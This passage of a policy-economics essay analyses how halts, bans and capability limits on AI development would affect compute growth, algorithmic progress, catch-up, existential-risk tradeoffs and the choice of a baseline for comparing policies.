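These calculations assume someone keeps paying for chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, OpenAI's plans imply that its data-centre capacity will grow about 2.5-fold a year until the end of 2027. Two more years at that rate would multiply it by about six. But companies build much of this capacity because they expect to train and sell better models, and a halt would remove that reason.

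If companies cancelled their orders for chips and data centers during a halt, the capacity could take years to return. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives construction times of two years for a 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene and four to five years for Meta's larger Hyperion site, and about two years for a major upgrade to a chip factory. A halt that stopped construction could therefore leave developers with fewer chips than they would have had, and delay progress for longer than the halt itself lasted.

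### What slower growth in computing power would do

One measure of AI capability is the time horizon, which is how long people take to do the software tasks that AI agents complete half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while computing power also grew exponentially. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modelled what would happen to the time horizon if computing power grew more slowly.

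In their model, the time horizon depends on the computing power used for training, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms through experiments, which need computing power too. Both sources of progress therefore slow down together:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth.

If computing power grows half as fast, the time horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven. Going from tasks that take a working day to tasks that take a working month requires about 4.4 doublings, which would take 61 months instead of 31. Each further doubling adds seven months of delay, as in the lasting slowdown.

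To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared language models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use the same algorithms, so they differ mainly in training compute. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with training compute, with a similar slope in both families, but the line flattened somewhat for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that two families are not much evidence.

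They then applied the formula to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80 per cent of the time arrives seven years late. If the flattening is real, the delays are longer. AI that completes week-long tasks, for example, arrives seven years late instead of two. The dates rely on data that end in 2025, so the relationship between computing power and delay is more useful than the dates.

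The model assumes that AI researchers cannot keep improving AI without more computing power. Adding human researchers changes little, since halving the growth of computing power would slow the growth of the time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50. But if AI could replace those researchers in very large numbers, the forecasts would no longer apply.

The same equations imply strong catch-up after some halts, although Whitfill and colleagues did not model a halt. In the equations, progress depends on how much computing power developers have, not on the date. If chips accumulated at the old rate during a halt and developers then used them all, algorithms would return to their old course within a few years at most. If chip production slowed as well, the delay would last. Chip production during a halt could therefore matter more than the halt's length.

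### Ideas that wait for bigger computers

Researchers could keep inventing better algorithms during a halt, but the value of an algorithm can depend on the size of the computer. Better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, according to an earlier estimate. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce this gain by removing innovations from a small language model and measuring how much more computing it then needed. The innovations they tested reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of ten, and adding others from published research brought the total to less than 100.

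They found much of the missing gain when they trained models of different sizes. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, needed 7.9 times less computing than an older design to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. When they extrapolated to the computing power of 2023, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data together accounted for 88 per cent of the gains they could explain, measured in logarithms. This is a long extrapolation, because their largest model had only 29 million parameters.

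If this pattern continues, a limit on training runs also limits what new algorithms can achieve. In an appendix, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) works out an extreme case in which capability can never exceed the square of training compute, however good the algorithms become. But it points out that researchers who could not get bigger computers would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well on small ones.

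Evidence on how ideas are found suggests faster progress during a halt. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much computing each took to develop. Developers could have produced half of them with no more computing than it took to train GPT-2 (2019), or with eight modern AI chips. Barnett concludes that limits on computing power alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

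These findings are compatible, because Barnett counts innovations while Gundlach and colleagues measure how much each one helps. Researchers might discover many ideas on small computers during a halt, but those ideas might not have their full effect until large training runs resumed. Progress would then look slow during the halt and become very fast afterwards.

### A pause that never quite ends

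In May 2026 Peter McCluskey, who writes the investment blog Bayesian Investor, published a model in which AI progress remains slower after a pause ends. In his scenario, job losses and accidents alarm governments, and an international agency restricts AI development for two years from the start of 2028. The limits apply to data centres above a threshold, roughly the level of the best AI released in 2026. Spending on training falls by 90 per cent, and AI capability improves at a fifth of its normal speed. After the pause, moderate regulation remains and capability improves at half the unrestricted speed.

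Without the pause, economic growth rises to 30 per cent a year by 2040. McCluskey presents this more as what markets would expect in 2028 than as his own forecast. The table shows the projected yearly revenue of the fast-growing part of the AI industry, with the lag calculated from his figures:

| Year | No pause | With pause | Years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $0.93 trillion | $0.93 trillion | 0 |
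| 2029 | $2.43 trillion | $1.22 trillion | 1.4 |
| 2035 | $32 trillion | $7.4 trillion | 3.5 |
| 2040 | $201 trillion | $26 trillion | 5.5 |

At the end of the pause, revenue is half of what it would have been without the pause. If it then grew at the no-pause rate, it would still be half in 2040, or about $101 trillion. But it grows only about 65 per cent as fast, which cuts 2040 revenue by almost three-quarters, to $26 trillion.

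The split in dollars depends on which effect we subtract first. If we subtract the pause first, the two lost years account for $100 trillion and the slower growth for $75 trillion. If we subtract the slower growth first, it accounts for $149 trillion and the lost years for $26 trillion. On average across the two orders, slower growth after the pause accounts for nearly two-thirds of the gap.

McCluskey's forecasts for share prices show a similar pattern. In his main case, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, immediately falls by 27.8 per cent. Lengthening the pause from one year to four increases the fall only from 27.5 to 29.6 per cent. Slowing progress after the pause from 75 to 30 per cent of its normal speed increases the fall from 24.5 to 30.3 per cent.

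The half-speed recovery is an assumption about later regulation, not evidence that pauses cause slowdowns. If governments would have regulated AI in the 2030s anyway, much of the $175 trillion gap is not a cost of the pause, but some of that amount is if the pause makes such regulation more likely.

The $175 trillion does not measure lost income. One reader objected that the model confuses the market with the economy. When investors sell shares in AI companies, they put the money into something else, and the lasting economic damage comes mainly through lower productivity. The revenue figures have a similar weakness, because some of what customers pay for AI would otherwise have gone to workers.

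Another reader thought two years was too short to make AI safe, especially since the pause would begin only after further progress. This reader expected humanity to be "long gone before 2040" after a short, messy pause, and wanted to know the economic effects of a pause lasting decades. McCluskey's scenario is a compromise that governments might reach, partly because of job losses, and it shows little of what would be lost by waiting until AI is safe.

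### Halts of other technologies

Past technologies offer little evidence about whether progress catches up after a delay. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looked for technologies that stopped advancing and then returned to their old trend, and found that this is uncommon. Land speed records partly caught up after a gap, but the faster progress did not last, and few people were working on them.

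A reader suggested warships as an example of rapid catch-up after a delay. Treaties between the world wars largely stopped the construction of new battleships until 1936, and one dataset shows the total tonnage of the American navy rising almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945. The post treats this dataset as unreliable because it mixes warships with supply ships and seems wrong by a factor of ten in places. The United States was also at war, and would have built many ships even if there had been no treaties.

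Still, the navy that emerged differed from the one the treaties had restricted. By the reader's count, the United States built ten new battleships and 141 aircraft carriers. Aircraft had kept improving while battleship construction was on hold. An AI halt could similarly change the direction of progress, for example if engineers spent it designing specialised chips or better robots.

### Whether the extra time makes AI safer

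A catch-up makes waiting cheaper, but it can also remove the time that the halt was supposed to provide. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that superintelligence built immediately would carry a 50 per cent risk of existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would lower the risk by about 1 percentage point. Suppose that the danger comes at stage 10 and that a catastrophe means extinction. With the same growth rates as before, the values are:

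| Course | Stage 10 arrives | Risk at stage 10 | Value without the risk | Value with the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast path | Year 10 | 40% | 341.7 | 228.0 |
| Catch-up | Year 10 | 40% | 341.3 | 227.7 |
| Plain shift | Year 12 | 38% | 340.4 | 236.6 |
| Lasting slowdown | Year 22 | 28% | 336.5 | 274.1 |

Catch-up has almost no economic cost, but it also brings no benefit, because dangerous AI arrives on the same date. The lasting slowdown has the highest economic cost and is still the best of the four by a wide margin. That ranking could change if safety research progressed much more slowly than McAleese guessed, or if AI would greatly extend people's lives, because many people would die during the extra years.

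The table treats every year of research as equally useful. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* warns that a pause followed by very rapid growth might be worse for safety than steady progress, because researchers would have less time with the most advanced models and society would have less time to get used to each one. If researchers learn most from the most capable systems, as Bostrom assumes, a pause followed by catch-up replaces their most useful years of research with less useful ones.

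Gan's model gives a reason to worry less about catch-up after a pause. At full speed, half of the danger in the model builds up over the months that risky models are in use, and the other half comes from increases in capability. Catch-up reduces the first kind by shortening the time each model is in use, and it leaves the second kind unchanged unless speed itself adds danger. A 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff therefore lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to about 70 per cent, even if safety research achieves nothing. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk.

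Developers do not have to use all the chips they have accumulated. In Gan's model, a laboratory that has paused for a year can resume its old pace, exactly a year behind schedule, by giving capability research one-eighth of its computing power instead of half. Much of the rest can go to safety research. A regulator could therefore try to prevent catch-up, so that the halt only delays progress, by limiting capability research's share of computing power afterwards. AI Impacts suggests a gradually rising limit on training, which would also prevent a sudden jump.

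Forethought prefers to stop the growth of computing power at first and let software improve slowly. Fewer chips would then be available if the agreement failed. Governments could also allow more chips later, whereas persuading them to destroy chips they already have is much harder. But new software can leak to secret projects more easily than hardware can. Forethought also accepts that adding computing power is probably the safer way to improve AI, because large models can reason in text that people can read.

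How much the accumulated chips matter also depends on how dangerous AI would have been without a halt. If extinction was already 99 per cent likely, a faster takeoff could add little risk. If the risk was 10 per cent, and a shortage of chips would have kept progress gradual, a halt that let chips accumulate could end the shortage and create the danger it was meant to prevent. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* acknowledges that a badly managed slowdown can leave the world worse off in this way, but still argues that even a simple one is probably better than none.

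## Which comparison path fits which policy

Governments should judge a law to slow AI as they judge other rules, by comparing what would happen with the law to what would happen without it. The comparison should include a world with no AI, or one that keeps today's models forever, only if the law would lead to that world.

The fast path needs the same check. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected AI companies to slow down voluntarily for safety reasons, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). If they would pause for a year anyway, a law imposing a two-year halt adds only one year of delay.

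A law's effects can also differ from what its text suggests. Bostrom warns that a pause with an exemption for national security could push AI work from companies into the military. The public would then have only older models while more dangerous ones kept improving in secret. To find the comparison path for a real proposal, we have to ask how it would affect the best models, the use of AI and later progress.

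### A ban with no end date

Yudkowsky and Soares want nations to ban, by treaty, advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. The frontier would stay where it was when the treaty took effect. Chips and new algorithms would not accumulate during the ban, so there would be little catch-up if it ended. Use of AI would depend on how much hardware the treaty left for running existing models. If it left plenty, the result would be a diffusion path, but if governments dismantled most large data centres, people might use less AI than they do now.

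The ban might not be permanent. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help humanity through the eventual transition to superintelligence. These people would need more than twenty years to grow up and train, so a fifty-year delay is a plausible guess.

In Jones's model with γ = 2, the risk cutoff is 4.3 per cent if the ban is permanent and 3.7 per cent if safe AI arrives after fifty years. Both figures assume that today's models add a percentage point to growth for the first ten years. If AI also halves mortality, the cutoffs are 28.6 and 18.8 per cent. Someone who expected that fall in mortality and put the risk of launching now at 22 per cent would prefer launching to a permanent ban, but would prefer a fifty-year ban to launching. Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence, so their verdict would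 be the same under either comparison.

### A halt of fixed length

Bostrom also describes a much narrower agreement, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a set period and inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle. Such a pause leads to a delayed-frontier path. On the assumptions above, a two-year halt that ends in safe AI has a cutoff of only 0.3 per cent.

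The method of inspection affects how much people can use AI during the halt. If inspection requires data centres to sit idle, they cannot serve customers. If inspectors could instead confirm that a centre was only running existing models, users might have more computing power than before, because training would no longer compete for it. A halt that covered only automated AI research would also let specialised models keep improving.

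A halt can change later policy too. Bostrom worries that if a pause comes too early, people will decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would do more good. A reader replied that this might have been true of a pause in 2023 but is unlikely in 2026. If Bostrom is right, the comparison path for an early halt should include a lower chance of a later halt.

### Limits that move

In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a policy with no fixed length. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that developers would have to show that their safeguards work before crossing each limit. The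 limits could loosen as confidence in safety grew and as people became more capable.

This policy could lead to almost any of the paths. If the safeguards are ready before the models reach a limit, the world stays on the fast path. If the safeguards are two years late, every later model is also two years late. If they are never good enough, capability freezes, though at a higher level than today's. Altman and Brockman accept that last possibility, since they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

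The comparison path also depends on what the limits measure. Pachocki proposed perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 is equivalent to guessing among eight equally likely options. The logarithm of perplexity is the model's loss, which falls as models improve. Under his proposal, developers would agree not to push loss below a certain value until they could understand and monitor AI well enough.

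Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. But loss describes a model after pretraining, before reinforcement learning teaches it to write code or solve science problems. Kaplan argues that loss therefore misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

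A limit on computing power would leave a different gap, because developers could still find ways to use the same chips more efficiently. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to computing power for this reason.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress. It uses 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Among models with the same perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, 52 per cent as fast as the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models.

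If the same ratio applied to all developers, a perplexity limit that never loosened would put the frontier almost two years behind the fast path after four years, and the gap would keep growing. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio is 35 to 75 per cent, which implies a gap of 1 to 2.6 years at the four-year point. Ivanov doubts that the result would hold if developers could improve models only after pretraining. They would put more effort into post-training, so the slowdown could be smaller. A limit of this kind causes a lasting slowdown, and modelling it as a frozen-capability path would greatly overstate the resulting losses.

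### When only one company or country slows down

If one company stops, its rivals keep going. The world then gets nearly the same frontier from someone else, a little later.

Bostrom says that leads among developers last only a few months. The best open-weight models, which come from Chinese companies, are falling behind the frontier only slowly. Ivanov puts their progress at 13.3 points a year, and Epoch AI puts that of the frontier as a whole at 16.6. At those rates, the time open-weight models take to match a new frontier model grows by about three months each year.

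Suppose a company is six months ahead of its closest rival. If it pauses for four months to run more safety tests, the frontier advances four months later than it would have, and the new model has had those tests. If it pauses for a year, the rival reaches the same frontier first, after six months, perhaps without the tests. Bostrom finds a pause within a developer's lead relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. The competitor might agree to stop too if the danger were clear enough.

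A company that ignores its rivals can badly misjudge what stopping would achieve. In Jones's model with γ = 2 and no change in mortality, launching AI with a 10 per cent risk of extinction is worth 307.5 units, and a world without AI is worth 325.0. Stopping therefore gains 17.5 units, or almost three years of life per person, if no one else launches AI. It gains nothing if a rival launches equally dangerous AI six months later, because that path is also worth 307.5.

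The rival's safety matters far more than the six months. Stopping gains 16.9 units if the rival's AI carries a 5 per cent risk, and loses 16.9 if it carries a 15 per cent risk. These figures assume that only the first launch matters and that one company's decision doesn't change what the others do. In practice, stopping could ease the pressure to race or encourage a rival to spend more.

A country that halts alone faces the same problem, but the effects on its residents can differ from the effects on the rest of the world. If it bans training but allows foreign models, its residents get almost the same AI as everyone else, while the profits and military advantage go abroad. If it bans foreign models too, its residents are left with something like the diffusion path. In both cases, they remain exposed to any catastrophe that starts elsewhere. Limits that American companies agreed among themselves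 would have the same weakness if Chinese companies did not join.

The cutoffs for these policies differ greatly, even when the AI that eventually arrives is safe:

| Policy | Best models | Use of today's models | Later progress | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent global ban | Stay at today's level | Spreads if enough hardware remains | None | 4.3% |
| Global ban for fifty years | Stay at today's level | Spreads if enough hardware remains | Resumes after fifty years | 3.7% |
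| Fixed limit on perplexity | Improve at half speed | Spreads | Falls further and further behind | 1.2% |
| Two-year global halt | Stay at today's level | Spreads | Resumes after two years | 0.3% |
| One company stops, six months ahead of its rival | Stay at today's level for six months | Spreads | Continues at the rival | 0.1% |

The perplexity row assumes that AI progress at half speed means growth of 6 per cent a year instead of 10. The other rows assume, as before, that today's models add a percentage point to growth for up to ten years.

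### When nobody knows where a policy will lead

A treaty could last, collapse or turn into something its drafters never intended. We can account for this by multiplying the value of each possible path by its probability and adding up the results.

Suppose a proposed ban has an even chance of lasting for ever, with growth of 2 per cent, and of collapsing at once, which puts the world back on the fast path with growth of 10 per cent. If AI is safe in the second case, the ban is worth

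0.5 × 325.0 + 0.5 × 341.7 = 333.3,

and the cutoff is 2.4 per cent. It would be a mistake to average the growth rates instead. Steady growth of 6 per cent is worth 337.5, which gives a cutoff of only 1.2 per cent. Raising growth from 2 to 6 per cent adds 12.5 units, but raising it from 6 to 10 adds only 4.2, so the average growth rate makes the ban look better than it is.

For income, the error goes the other way. After fifty years, income is 2.7 times today's level at 2 per cent growth and 117 times at 10 per cent, an average of 60 times. At the average growth rate of 6 per cent, it is 18 times.

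Averaging the cutoffs works as long as every path is compared with the same fast path. In this example, the permanent ban has a cutoff of 4.9 per cent and the collapsed ban has a cutoff of zero, so their average is 2.4 per cent.

Better measurements could make the probabilities easier to estimate. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. If developers published such figures during a halt, outsiders could better judge whether capability had stopped rising.

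### How a delay can become permanent

A critic of Bostrom's paper asked whether its models would ever lead to a launch. Suppose the model's result is a three-year wait. A year later, some people have died and others have been born, and the average person still has 40 years left. The critic argued that, because the model includes only people alive when someone runs it, running it again would give another three-year wait, that year and every year after.

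Bostrom answered another objection from this critic but had not answered this one by August 2026. He could reply using the formula in the paper, in which the best wait depends on the risk as well as on life expectancy, because safety research lowers the risk during the wait. If the risk starts at about 25.6 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is three years at the start. After one year the risk is 23 per cent and the best wait is two more years. After three years the risk is 18.6 per cent and the best choice under the model is to launch then, as originally planned.

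If the research fails, planners could keep extending the delay indefinitely, as the critic fears, with each extension looking reasonable at the time. If the risk is still 25.6 per cent after a year, and they still expect it to fall by a tenth over the next year, the best choice under the formula is to wait another three years. If they instead concluded that safety research lowers the risk by only 1 per cent a year, the best choice under the model would be to launch at once, because waiting would achieve too little.

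Concern for future generations lengthens the best wait. *full speed ahead* remarks on Bostrom's "single-minded focus on people alive today", and another commenter on Bostrom's paper tested how much this focus affects the result. With an initial risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait for people alive today is eight months. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations, they could wait about 11 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19 to 6 per cent.

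People can also keep putting off a launch they still intend to make. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to go in but hesitates at the edge of the cold water. Competition would probably stop AI developers from hesitating forever. But an international body with the power to decide for everyone could keep postponing, so effective enforcement of a global halt also makes the halt more likely to become permanent.

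A simple calculation shows how "later" turns into "never". Suppose an agency reviews a halt every three years, and AI is safe whenever the agency allows it. Leaving aside any gains from today's models, these are the cutoffs in Jones's model:

| Chance of postponement at each review | Average delay | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 years | 0.6% |
| 50% | 6 years | 1.0% |
| 90% | 30 years | 2.7% |
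| 100% | For ever | 4.9% |

Averaging the launch dates is also misleading, because a delay of exactly 30 years would have a cutoff of 3.4 per cent instead of 2.7.

A halt that expires unless legislators renew it is less likely to become permanent than one that continues until they repeal it. But if the halt expires on a fixed date, development can resume before anyone has made AI safe. Another reader of Bostrom's paper thinks a realistic global pause would have no fixed length and would last until the world agreed either that AI was safe or that the risk was worth taking. Such a pause should count partly as a delay and partly as a permanent ban.

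### The case for one standard path

If every study chooses a path to suit its policy, the results are hard to compare. A standard path, such as an economy without AI that grows at 2 per cent a year, would solve this and give analysts less room to bias the result.

A standard comparison path does no harm if a study measures every option against it. In Jones's model, fast AI is worth 16.7 more than no AI, and safe AI after a ten-year delay is worth 11.2 more than no AI. The loss from the delay is the difference, 5.5, because the value of the no-AI path cancels out. But if the study reports a value only for fast AI, readers may take 16.7 as the loss from the delay, which is about three times the correct figure.

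Studies could avoid this by reporting several paths under the same assumptions about mortality, discounting and the value of consumption. Readers could then apply their own probabilities. A reader who thought a treaty equally likely to lead to the diffusion path or to safe AI after ten years would average the cutoffs of 4.3 and 1.6 per cent to get 3.0. One who expected the treaty to collapse could use the same study.

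Even if a study reported several paths, readers would not know which one a policy leads to, or how dangerous AI would still be after a delay. If the study gave separate values for the waiting years and for everything after them, readers could reduce the later value by their own estimate of the remaining risk.
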